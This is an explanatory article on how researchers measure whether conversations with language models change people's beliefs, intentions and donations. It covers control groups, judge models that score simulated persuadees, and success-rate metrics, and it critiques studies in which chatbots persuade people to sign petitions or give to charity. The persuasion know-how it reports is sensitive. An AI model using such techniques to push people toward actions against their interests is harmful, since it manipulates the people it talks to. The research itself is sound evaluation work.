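# Measuring whether conversations with language models change people's attitudes, intentions and actions

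## What persuasion measures try to capture

Persuasion is the attempt to change another person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt it in conversation, and computer scientists, political scientists and psychologists have run many studies of how well they do it. To put a number on persuasion, some researchers record what people did with their money, some record answers on a rating scale, and others record only whether readers found a message convincing.

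A fundraising task that dialogue researchers have reused for years shows the choices involved in measuring persuasion. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had one member of each pair (the persuader) ask the other (the persuadee) to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Both first completed a survey on personality, moral outlook, values and decision style. The researchers then assigned the roles at random, gave the persuaders tips on strategy, and told the persuadees only that they would talk about a charity. After at least ten typed turns, each person privately entered a donation, up to the full task payment, and completed a second survey. The researchers collected 1,017 dialogues, and 545 of the persuadees (54%) donated.

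### Belief, attitude, intention and action

In a dialogue that Wang and colleagues print as an example, the persuader describes the charity's work and the persuadee ends by agreeing to give 30 cents. Such a conversation could have changed four different things:

- **Belief** is what the persuadee accepts as true, for instance that a donation reaches children in Syria.
- **Attitude** is how far the persuadee favours the charity.
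- **Intention** is what the persuadee plans to do, or says they plan to do.
- **Action** is what the persuadee does, here giving up 30 cents of pay.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), makes nearly the same distinctions but groups intention and action together. It separates all of these from proxy measures, such as ratings of how convincing a message is, which can be high even when readers still disagree with the message.

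The charity task measures intentions and actions, but not beliefs or attitudes. Annotators labelled stated intention in 300 of the dialogues by noting whether the persuadee agreed to donate. The text box recorded the donation itself. The surveys covered only the participants themselves and their engagement in the conversation, so the data contain no before-and-after measure of what participants believed about Save the Children or how much they favoured it.

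Measuring one kind of outcome does not show whether the others changed. In the charity task, some of the people being persuaded promised a donation in the chat and then gave less or nothing. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which talking to a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not their beliefs that it is nice or normal.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on actions. Its two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, measured both. Chatbots urged people to support a petition and actually sign it. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the chatbot versions that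 most increased support for the petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, although with so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The experiments therefore give developers no evidence that the chatbot with the largest effect on attitudes will also be the best at getting people to act.

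### Control groups and random assignment

The figure of 54% describes what happened after the conversations. It is not yet a persuasive effect, because some of those people would have given money without any persuasion. The persuadee in the example dialogue mentions running a small charity in the Philippines with a husband, and it is hard to give the persuader full credit for those 30 cents. The quantity of interest is a difference:

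persuasive effect = share who donate after persuasion − share who would have donated without it

In the charity task, 54% of persuadees gave. If 10% would have given anyway, the effect is 44 percentage points, but if 50% would have, it is only 4. The data from the charity task can't show which estimate is closer, because every persuadee talked with a persuader.

The share of people who agree with a claim after reading an article can overstate the article's effect, because some would have agreed anyway. Noels and colleagues cite a propaganda experiment in which 47% of people agreed with a claim after reading a human-written article for it. About 24% of people who had read no article also agreed, so the article's effect was about 23 percentage points, roughly half the raw figure.

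Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the conversation, so they compare a group that goes through the persuasion with a control group that does not, and assign people to the groups at random. Random assignment matters because people differ in how ready they are to give. In the charity task, older persuadees and those who scored higher on agreeableness were more likely to donate. If the researchers had compared persuadees with people who chose to skip the conversation, such differences would have mixed with the effect of the conversation. Random assignment spreads these differences over both groups, and the remaining imbalance shrinks as the groups grow.

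Wang and colleagues used random assignment only to decide who would be persuader and who persuadee. The persuaders could donate too, and 42% did, 12 percentage points fewer than the persuadees. This difference does not reliably measure the effect of being persuaded, because the persuaders are a poor substitute for people whom nobody had approached. They had spent the conversation making the case for the charity, and some had promised a gift of their own as a tactic.

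The study also did not randomly assign what the persuaders said. Of ten persuasion strategies, only explaining how to donate was associated with a significantly higher chance of a donation. The researchers point out that persuadees who already meant to give may have asked how to do it. In that case, the intention to give would have led to the explanation.

A recent experiment includes the missing group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also raised money for Save the Children through typed conversation. They randomly assigned people to chat with a professional canvasser, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject, then let them donate any part of a £1 bonus. The neutral chat is an active control. Because people in that group also talk to a chatbot, the comparison separates the effect of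 persuasion from that of chatting. Among the 2,888 people analysed, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, with considerable uncertainty (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence), and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Even with a control group, the answer depends on which outcome the researchers measure. The average gift was 14.7 pence higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher. The share of people who gave, which is what the 54% figure measures, would not have shown that donors who talked to the AI also gave more.

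### Validity and reliability

A measure is valid if it captures what its users think it captures, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The text box in the charity task is almost perfectly reliable, since everyone who reads the entry gets the same amount. It is also a valid record of what people gave, but it is not a valid measure of persuasive effect, because it doesn't separate gifts that the conversation produced from gifts that people would have made anyway. Validity therefore depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw.

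Reliability takes more work where people have to use judgement. To label the persuaders' sentences by strategy, Wang and colleagues employed four coders and checked their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders practised on five conversations until alpha exceeded 0.70 for every category, then coded the remaining conversations separately, so the figure comes from a very small trial set. Alpha also measures only consistency, so all four coders could label a sentence an emotional appeal even if the persuadee felt nothing.

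### Two research traditions

One approach to these problems, dialogue engineering, aims to build a better persuader. Wang and colleagues collected their conversations as groundwork for an automated one. Engineers typically report a success rate, the share of dialogues that end in the outcome they defined as success. They often replace the person being persuaded with a simulated persuadee, a language model prompted to play that role. Noels and colleagues describe simulations with 18 and 25 such characters, each with its own background. Engineers can then test many versions of a system quickly and cheaply, but the results carry over to people only if the models react and resist as people do.

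Survey experiments come from political science and psychology, where the usual aim is to estimate how much a message or conversation moves people. The three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran before their fundraising study are typical. People rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a conversation with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or a neutral chatbot, and rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between a persuasion group and the control group, adjusted statistically for people's initial ratings. In the first experiment, ordinary online workers moved their partners by 4.7 points, and the AI moved its partners by 8.2 points more than that. Such studies need many participants, and the whole project required 6,923 human persuadees. Most survey experiments on AI persuasion also measure only what people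 say they think.

Engineers often leave out a control group, which is defensible when the aim is only to rank two systems. Suppose 80% of people donate after talking to one chatbot and 60% of a comparable group donate after talking to another, and an unknown share *c* would have donated anyway. The difference between the two effects is (80 − *c*) − (60 − *c*), which is 20 points whatever the value of *c*. However, whether either chatbot persuades anybody does depend on *c*. If *c* is 60, the weaker chatbot has not increased donations at all, and nobody could tell this from its success rate alone.

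### Many outcomes under one name

The range of outcomes makes it hard to combine studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the results of separate studies into one estimate of how language models compare with human persuaders. From 112 screened records, it kept seven studies with 17,422 participants, which yielded twelve estimates based on six different outcomes.

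| Outcome | Estimates | Classed as | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | Attitude | Conversation |
| Policy support | 3 | Attitude | Single message |
| Perceived effectiveness of the message | 2 | Attitude | Single message |
| Agreement with a claim | 1 | Attitude | Single message |
| Behavioural intention | 1 | Intention | Single message |
| Compliance | 1 | Behaviour | Conversation |

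From each study, Hölbling and colleagues took the outcome closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour, and they used ratings of a message's effectiveness only where a study offered nothing better. This rule is reasonable, but it picks the best outcome available in each study, so the outcomes still differ across studies. The analysis counted both estimates of perceived effectiveness as attitudes, although Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion. The only behaviour in the set is compliance in a quiz, where people with money at stake chose an answer that the persuader had argued for, which is quite different from donating one's pay.

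The authors put the results on a common scale by converting each to Hedges' *g*, which is the language model's average minus the human's, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The conversion removes the units of the original scales but not the differences in what they measure. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in how convincing a vaccine message seems counts the same as an equal difference in support for a policy.

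The pooled result was *g* = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which shows no detectable average difference between models and humans. As with the two imaginary chatbots, this comparison lacks a control group that nobody tried to persuade, so a value near zero could mean that both persuade strongly and equally well or that neither persuades at all. The result is also dated, because the literature search ended in May 2025 and some of the studies used GPT-3. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they tested, including champion debaters.

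The twelve estimates behind the average also differ considerably, and about 76% of the variation among them goes beyond what sampling error would produce. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model, the topic or the format explained this variation, but did not test the type of outcome. None of the three factors was significant on its own. In a statistical model that included all three, language models' persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in single messages, though Hölbling and colleagues caution that twelve estimates are too few for such a model. In the table, every conversation study measured attitude change or compliance, and every single-message study measured something else. The apparent advantage of conversation could therefore come partly or wholly from the choice of outcome.

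A single study can also measure different outcomes. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) tested persuasive chatbots on the Save the Children task with simulated persuadees instead of people. They scored each persuadee's intention to donate on a five-level scale after every turn, calculated success rates from those scores, and asked human annotators to judge how persuasive and how realistic the dialogues were.

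## Scoring a persuadee's intention during a dialogue

The five-level scale that Nozue and colleagues use to score intention comes from GDP-Zero, a planning tool that helps a chatbot choose its next move in the Save the Children task. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) introduced the tool in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*. For moves such as an emotional appeal or a request for a donation, GDP-Zero uses a language model to write the exchanges that might follow and estimates how promising each move is. That estimate requires a number for how inclined the persuadee is to donate.

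### From a transcript to a number

GDP-Zero produces the number in four steps:

1. It adds a line to the end of the transcript, in which the persuader asks whether the persuadee would be interested in donating to Save the Children.
2. A language model, in this case a 2023 version of ChatGPT, plays the persuadee and answers the question ten times.
3. Each answer carries one of five labels, and each label has a value: −1 for "no donation", −0.5 for "negative reaction", 0 for "neutral", 0.5 for "positive reaction" and 1 for "donation".
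4. GDP-Zero averages the values.

In an example that Yu and colleagues print, the persuadee has just heard what the charity does and called it a great cause. The example lists eight sampled answers, of which five are neutral, two are positive and one is a donation:

value = (5 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.25

This value does not behave like a probability, although Yu and colleagues treat it as the probability that the conversation will succeed. Only one answer in eight was a donation, and the value can fall below zero. Averaging also hides disagreement, since ten neutral answers give 0, as do five donations and five refusals. These faults matter less in a planning tool, which only has to find a better next move. Yu and colleagues also had people talk to the finished chatbot afterwards and rate it.

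Nozue and colleagues use the same five classes to decide whether persuasion has happened. They number them from 1 (donation) to 5 (no donation), so a lower number means a stronger intention. After every turn, the language model GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge. Its prompt tells it to play the persuadee and contains three things:

- a persona, written from nine attributes of a real participant in Wang and colleagues' study, including age, income, religion and personality
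- a description of how willing the persuadee was to donate at the start
- the conversation so far.

The prompt ends with the donation question, which the model answers ten times per turn, each time with only a label. If most answers are "donation", the dialogue ends and counts as a success. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of ten turns.

In one of the paper's failed dialogues, the chatbot opens by asking whether the persuadee knows of Save the Children. The persuadee replies, "No, I don't know much," and the judge's label is 5, no donation. At the fourth turn the chatbot suggests starting with $1. The persuadee is being careful with money and can't consider it, and the label is again 5. Later the chatbot describes a dollar bringing hope to a child affected by war. The persuadee says this sounds wonderful but they still can't afford it right now, and the label stays at 5.

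The persuadee's words do not support the first of these labels. Level 5 means the persuadee explicitly refuses to donate, but nobody had mentioned a donation yet. In the example conversation that Yu and colleagues use, a persuadee answers nearly the same question with "No I have not", and that answer is labelled neutral.

The label is defensible if the judge is predicting how the persuadee would answer a request for money, since someone who has decided not to give would refuse. But if so, the information came from the prompt's description of the persuadee, because the conversation had barely begun. This persuadee almost certainly started as an "explicit non-donor", because across the Japanese and English versions of Nozue and colleagues' test, 449 of the 450 dialogues that ended at level 5 had also started there.

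### Two sets of labels

The levels at the start of a dialogue and the levels after each turn share their numbers but not their labels:

| Level | Label at the start | Label after each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very keen | Donation |
| 2 | Keen | Positive reaction |
| 3 | Undecided | Neutral |
| 4 | Initially reluctant | Negative reaction |
| 5 | Explicit non-donor | No donation |

The starting labels mostly describe the persuadee's state of mind, while the later ones describe what the persuadee says. A "very keen" persuadee who responds warmly but never commits therefore moves from level 1 to level 2, even if their enthusiasm has not changed. Nozue and colleagues measure improvement by subtracting the final level from the starting level, so this counts as a decline. It happened in only four of the 365 Japanese dialogues with very keen persuadees.

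A more serious difficulty is that the researchers assigned the starting level instead of measuring it. They told each simulated persuadee how willing to be, and the subtraction is valid only if the simulation complied. They could have avoided this by asking the judge the donation question before the first message and using its answer as the baseline.

Subtraction also treats the levels as equally far apart, and so do GDP-Zero's values. Suppose one chatbot moves a persuadee from level 5 to level 3, and another moves a persuadee from level 3 to level 2. The first appears to have achieved twice as much. But if moving from neutral (level 3) to positive (level 2) takes three times as much persuasion as moving from level 5 to 4 or from 4 to 3, the second chatbot has achieved more. Equal and unequal spacing both fit the order of the categories, and the category descriptions don't specify how far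 apart the levels are.

The results weakly suggest that the steps between levels are uneven. In the Japanese test, 26 explicit non-donors softened without agreeing to donate. Only four finished at level 4, the nearest level, while sixteen finished at level 3 and six at level 2. Nozue and colleagues also publish the number of persuadees who finished at each level, which can be interpreted without assuming how far apart the levels are.

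### Ten votes at temperature 0

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Yu and colleagues set it to 1.1, so their ten answers could differ and the spread gave some information. Nozue and colleagues set it to 0 to minimize variation. At 0, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so ten votes provide little more information than one.

The temperature matters most in borderline cases. Suppose the model gives "donation" a 55% chance and "positive reaction" a 45% chance. At a temperature of 1, "donation" would win more than half of the ten votes only about half the time. At a temperature of 0, it would normally win all ten, so a near tie would look unanimous. A higher temperature would show the uncertainty but wouldn't remove a bias, because every vote comes from the same model and prompt.

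### Scoring the persona instead of the conversation

Showing the judge the persuadee's persona may help it interpret their replies. "That sounds wonderful" may mean less from someone who is polite to everybody than from someone who is hard to please. But the judge may guess from the persona how such a person would answer, and give little weight to the conversation.

In Japanese, 299 of the 395 failed dialogues (76%) ended at the persuadee's starting level of intention, as did 606 of 750 (81%) in English. Nozue and colleagues conclude that persuadees who are not won over tend to keep their initial intention. But the judge may have simply repeated the starting level from its prompt. Because the simulated persuadee and the judge received the same description, it is impossible to distinguish between these explanations from the final levels alone.

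To test how much the judge relies on the persuadee's described persona or starting level of intention, researchers could give it the same transcript with a different description or none. If the label changes to match the description, the judge is mostly scoring the description rather than the conversation.

### How well models infer what people think

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model playing a persuadee will respond as the person would. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

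Chen and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, as with Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, the model that Nozue and colleagues used as their judge, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had changed a view, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right about 54% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 59%. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a judge is correct. All the models became less likely to say that a view had changed when the prompt asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers.

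These figures probably understate how well a judge does in a donation dialogue. Nozue and colleagues' judge sees the persuadee's replies, while the models on the forum task saw only the original post and the argument against it. Some posters may also have ignored an argument that would have convinced them. But one of the models' errors, giving emotional appeals less weight than people did, could affect comparisons between chatbots. In Nozue and colleagues' Japanese test, emotional appeals made up 49% of the strategies used by the chatbot limited to Wang and colleagues' ten strategies, and 25% of those used by the best-performing chatbot. If the judge has the same bias, it would favour the best-performing chatbot.

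Models did better on multiple-choice questions. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, took 200 ChangeMyView discussions, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each exchange, including the poster's response, and wrote a total of 1,200 questions about the poster's belief, emotion and intent at the end. Each question had one correct and three incorrect answers. The tested models saw the original post and the persuader's reply but not the poster's response, so they had to predict the poster's state of mind.

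Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the models on all three kinds of question, with 83% correct on belief, 80.5% on intent and 59% on emotion. Guessing would give 25%. The smallest model, Gemma-4B, scored 50%, 54.5% and 20.5%. Three human participants averaged 70%, 72.5% and 60%, and the best of them beat every model, but they answered only 40 questions of each kind.

We can learn little about intentions to donate from the intent score, because Zamani and colleagues use "intent" to mean what a poster is trying to do in the conversation, such as challenging a comparison. The answers counted as correct are also one model's interpretation of a written response. Three annotators checked a tenth of the material and found the answers accurate, rating them 4.7 out of 5 on average. Even though they could read the response, the annotators agreed less well about intent (kappa 0.71) and emotion (0.62) than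 about belief (0.91).

Zamani and colleagues also asked the models which of the two replies had changed the poster's view. The best model was right 76% of the time, but always choosing the longer reply would have been right 65.5% of the time. Judging intention is harder because the judge must decide whether a single conversation succeeded, without a second one to compare it with.

### Persuading without understanding the persuadee

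A model that persuades people well may not understand them, so it may not be a good judge of their intentions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion requires this understanding. Theory of mind is the ability to explain people's behaviour by what they believe and want, and planning theory of mind is the ability to use such explanations to change what people do.

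In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like or dislike, and the target is missing four of the nine resulting facts. Learning two particular facts will lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but a target who learns all nine will choose a different one. The persuader has to work out what the target knows and wants, then reveal only the facts that help. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in only half of the conditions.

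The researchers compared how well human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, persuaded three kinds of target. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Knowledge and preferences hidden | Knowledge and preferences shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that responds only to relevant facts | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| | People | 29% | 22% |
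| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 could not see the bot's knowledge and preferences, it did no better than chance. When it could not see those of human targets, it did at least as well as human persuaders, but its leads of 17 and 6 percentage points were not statistically significant. When o3 could see the target's knowledge and preferences, it beat human persuaders in all three experiments.

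In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3 rarely asked people what they knew or wanted (0.4 questions per game) and instead gave them a lot of information. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of those conversations, whereas people accepted it in 51%. People may have been easier to persuade because they volunteered their preferences, which the bot never did, and because some were happy to go along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it. The experiments therefore show that o3 could persuade people without asking about their minds, but it may still have made inferences from what they said.

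The experiments with human targets also excluded more than half of their games, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their assigned or stated preferences. The 94% figure comes from just 18 games. o3's failure against the bot could reflect poor planning or memory as well as poor understanding.

Even so, persuasive skill is weak evidence that a model can judge intention. A persuader can succeed by making many arguments, even if it infers little about the persuadee, but judging intention depends entirely on that inference. The gap between 6% and 65% also fits the concern about personas, since o3 used a target's preferences well when they were in its prompt but made poor use of the chance to discover them.

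### Checking the judge against people

Nozue and colleagues did not compare the judge's labels with anyone's self-reported intention. They could not have done so in their test, because a simulated persuadee has no intention apart from what the model writes.

For a proper check, researchers would need to ask real persuadees privately how willing they were to donate, before the conversation and after every message from the persuader, using the same five descriptions each time. The judge would then score the transcripts without seeing those answers. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected turn-by-turn reports from people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, but these were about agreement with debating propositions, not donations. Repeated questions might affect the answers, so a comparison group should answer only at the beginning and the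 end.

Overall agreement would not be enough to validate the judge, because if most people's intentions barely move, a judge that repeats the starting level will usually be right. A useful judge has to beat that simple rule and detect the changes. Its errors should also be similar for each chatbot. A judge that overestimates intentions equally for two chatbots may still rank them correctly, but overestimating only for the more talkative one would bias the comparison in its favor.

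The personas in Nozue and colleagues' test come from 300 of Wang and colleagues' persuadees, whose real conversations and donations are on record. Researchers could begin by running the judge on those conversations to see how often the persuadees it labels "donation" actually donated. Since some persuadees did not keep their promises, the comparison would also show how often the judge labels a polite yes as a firm intention.

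## Success rates and average improvement

After a judge has scored each persuadee's intention, researchers summarize hundreds of dialogues in a few numbers for each chatbot. Nozue and colleagues report a success rate, two averages of dialogue length and an average improvement in intention. These numbers depend heavily on which dialogues are included in each average. In their results, the chatbot with the second-highest success rate has the lowest average improvement.

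The researchers tested five chatbots, all built on the language model GPT-4o, with 300 simulated persuadees each:

- **Simple** has only a description of the task and the conversation so far.
- **ProCoT-p4g** also picks one of the ten persuasion strategies from Wang and colleagues' fundraising study before it writes each message.
- **ProCoT-rich** picks from 31 strategies, which the researchers gathered from psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory.
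- **ProCoT-p4g-desc** and **ProCoT-rich-desc** use the same two lists, with a description of each strategy.

### The four formulas

The formula for the success rate (SR) is:

SR = successful dialogues ÷ all dialogues

Average turns (AT) measures how long the dialogues last, where a turn is one message from each side:

AT = turns in all dialogues ÷ all dialogues

Average turns in successful dialogues (AT-SD) leaves out the failures:

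AT-SD = turns in successful dialogues ÷ successful dialogues

Average intention improvement (AII) leaves out the successes. It is positive when intentions strengthen, because level 1 is the strongest:

AII = sum of (starting level − final level) over failed dialogues ÷ failed dialogues

Every failed dialogue runs to the limit of ten turns, which links the first three numbers:

AT = SR × AT-SD + (1 − SR) × 10

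Average turns (AT) depends on both how often a method succeeds and how quickly. In successful dialogues, Simple and ProCoT-rich-desc needed almost the same number of turns, 5.271 and 5.268. Over all dialogues, they averaged 7.383 and 6.057, and nearly all of that gap comes from Simple failing more often.

AT-SD has a different weakness, because each chatbot succeeds with different persuadees. About three quarters of the persuadees Simple convinced were keen to donate from the start, compared with half of those ProCoT-rich-desc convinced. If keen persuadees agree sooner, ProCoT-rich-desc may be faster than Simple with any given persuadee.

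### Strict and lenient success

Nozue and colleagues counted only an explicit intention to donate as a success. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a looser rule for the same task. After each turn, they asked the simulated persuadee whether it would be interested in donating. If the answer was positive, they ended the dialogue and counted it as a success.

*MA²P* (2026), a framework for persuasive chatbots, uses an even looser rule. Under its judge's prompt, a dialogue counts as a success if the persuadee shows clear interest, approval or a wish to learn more, or if the judge believes it would have been persuaded in the persuadee's place. The persuadee in Nozue and colleagues' failed dialogue, who found the idea wonderful but unaffordable, could count as persuaded under this rule without agreeing to give anything.

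In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) average the judge's answers and declare success once the average reaches a threshold. They studied negotiation, tutoring and emotional support, but the same rule could apply to donations. On GDP-Zero's scale, a positive reaction scores 0.5 and a donation scores 1. With a threshold of 0.5, ten positive reactions and no donation would count as success because their average is 0.5.

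Nozue and colleagues' published counts allow a rough estimate of how much the rule matters. If a final "positive reaction" also counted as success, Simple's rate would rise from 55% to 64% and ProCoT-rich-desc's from 83% to 86%, narrowing the gap between them from 28 percentage points to 22. A chatbot tested under the looser rule would probably score higher than this, because the dialogue would also end in success for persuadees who reacted positively but later became less receptive.

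Across papers, success rates can depend more on the persuadees than on the success rule. A plain language model succeeded in 9.3% of Zhang and colleagues' dialogues under the lenient rule and in 55.3% of Nozue and colleagues' dialogues under the strict one. Zhang and colleagues told every persuadee to begin with little willingness to donate and gave it a list of ways to resist, such as doubting the charity or stalling. Nozue and colleagues dropped the list because it made the replies repetitive, and told many persuadees to start out willing. The two teams also used different language models.

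Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UP-NRPA*, report a 100% success rate on the donation task for their best system. Their paper and Zhang and colleagues' give success rates for several of the same methods, including Deng and colleagues' planner (PPDPP) and Zhang and colleagues' own (TRIP):

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 9.3% | 46.8% |
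| ProCoT | 18.3% | 54.3% |
| GDP-Zero | 24.7% | 32.8% |
| PPDPP | 32.3% | 46.3% |
| TRIP | 55.3% | 49.5% |

The systems' order changes as well as their rates, with GDP-Zero dropping from third place to last, below the plain model. The 100% figure is therefore not evidence that the new system would beat one that scored 83% in another paper.

### Persuadees who were already willing

A success rate counts persuadees who were already favourable the same as those who changed their minds. Of Nozue and colleagues' 300 persuadees, 73 started as very keen and 56 as keen, so 129 (43%) were favourable to donating before the chatbot's first message. Of the other 171, 56 were undecided, 53 were reluctant and 62 were explicit non-donors. These group sizes follow from the study's published success rates for each starting level, and its table of starting and final levels confirms them.

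Even Simple succeeded with 123 of the 129 keen persuadees, so the chatbots' success rates could differ little in this group. Among the other 171, Simple succeeded with 43 and ProCoT-rich-desc with 124. That is a difference of 47 percentage points among these 171, compared with 28 points overall.

In the table below, the overall success rate and AII are Nozue and colleagues' figures. The other two columns are new calculations from their counts. The last column gives the average gain in levels over all 300 dialogues, counting each success as a move to level 1.

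| Chatbot | Success, all 300 | Success, 171 not keen at the start | AII, failures only | Average gain, all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55.3% | 25.1% | 0.261 | 0.66 |
| ProCoT-p4g | 76.0% | 58.5% | 0.417 | 1.21 |
| ProCoT-p4g-desc | 70.7% | 50.3% | 0.318 | 1.03 |
| ProCoT-rich | 83.0% | 70.2% | 0.216 | 1.35 |
| ProCoT-rich-desc | 83.3% | 72.5% | 0.480 | 1.43 |

All five chatbots faced the same mix of starting levels, so the mix did not favour any of them. When persuaders face different groups, the mix can distort the comparison. In *DiPS* (2026), human and AI operators tried to persuade four resident characters to evacuate. The human operators succeeded in 68 of 76 conversations (89%) and the AI operators in 56 of 78 (72%). But 45 of the AI's conversations were with one character, whom it usually convinced, compared with only 12 of the human operators' conversations. *DiPS* reports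 the counts for each character, so readers can correct for this difference. If the AI had kept its success rate with each character but met them in the same proportions as the human operators did, its overall rate would have been about 65%, and the gap would have been 25 points instead of 18. However, some of the AI's rates come from fewer than ten conversations.

### How persuading more people can lower AII

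ProCoT-rich succeeded in 249 dialogues and Simple in 166, yet Simple has the higher AII. The counts reproduce both published figures:

Simple: 35 levels gained ÷ 134 failed dialogues = 0.261

ProCoT-rich: 11 levels gained ÷ 51 failed dialogues = 0.216

Over all 300 dialogues, the order reverses:

Simple: 197 levels gained ÷ 300 dialogues = 0.66

ProCoT-rich: 406 levels gained ÷ 300 dialogues = 1.35

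AII ranks them in the opposite order because its average excludes persuadees who agree to donate. Simple moved three explicit non-donors from level 5 to level 2, which added three levels each to its total. If it had done better and persuaded one of the three to donate, its total would have fallen to 32 levels over 133 failures, and its AII would have fallen from 0.261 to 0.241.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale among the 56 undecided persuadees. Simple persuaded 25 to donate, moved 12 up one level and left 19 where they started. ProCoT-rich persuaded 50, moved one up a level and left five where they started. ProCoT-rich probably persuaded most of the people whom Simple moved up only one level, which left the people who were hardest to move in its failed group.

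The lower AII comes from differences among persuadees who started at the same level, not from a different mix of starting levels. Explicit non-donors, who seldom moved, made up 43% of Simple's failures and 65% of ProCoT-rich's. But if Simple's failures had contained the same mix as ProCoT-rich's, with its average improvement at each level unchanged, Simple's AII would have been 0.259, almost exactly what it was.

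Nozue and colleagues introduced AII to describe what happened to the persuadees who did not donate, and it can still do that. But it can't fairly rank chatbots with different success rates, because the kinds of people who don't donate can differ depending on which chatbot they talked to. Averaging over all dialogues removes this problem, although it still treats the five levels as equally spaced.

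Wang, Zhang and colleagues also use the soft success rate, which includes every dialogue. It averages values for the persuadee's final response: −1 for a refusal, −0.5 for a neutral response, 0.1 for a positive inclination and 1 for an agreement to donate. It avoids the selection problem but ignores the persuadee's initial willingness to donate, so a chatbot gets full credit when someone who was already willing agrees.

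### Sampling error

ProCoT-rich-desc's lead over ProCoT-rich, 83.3% to 83.0%, is a single dialogue. For a success rate *p* from *n* dialogues, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error for both chatbots is about 4 percentage points either way, so the results do not show which is better. The 28-point gap between Simple and ProCoT-rich-desc is far too large to be due to chance.

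Margins of error are wider in smaller groups. Among the 62 explicit non-donors, ProCoT-rich-desc succeeded with 31 and ProCoT-rich with 29, and each rate has a margin of about 12 percentage points. AII is also imprecise, because it averages only failed dialogues and successful chatbots have few of them. The difference in AII between Simple and ProCoT-rich, 0.045, is less than half its standard error. Nozue and colleagues highlight ProCoT-rich-desc's AII of 1.100 among reluctant persuadees, but that figure comes from ten dialogues, in which three persuadees rose two levels, five rose one and two did not move.

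Tests with people are usually smaller. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 dialogues with human participants for each chatbot. With a sample of that size, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

These formulas account only for chance variation between dialogues. Using a different model or prompt for the persuadee could also change the results, and another 10,000 dialogues with the same simulation would not show by how much.

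### Ending at the first yes

Nozue and colleagues' dialogues end as soon as the judge decides that the persuadee will donate, so the persuadee has no chance to change their mind. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a commitment rate, which is the share of dialogues that contain any promise to donate, and a main measure that counts only voluntary promises that still stand when the dialogue ends. The difference between the two would show how often persuadees take a promise back.

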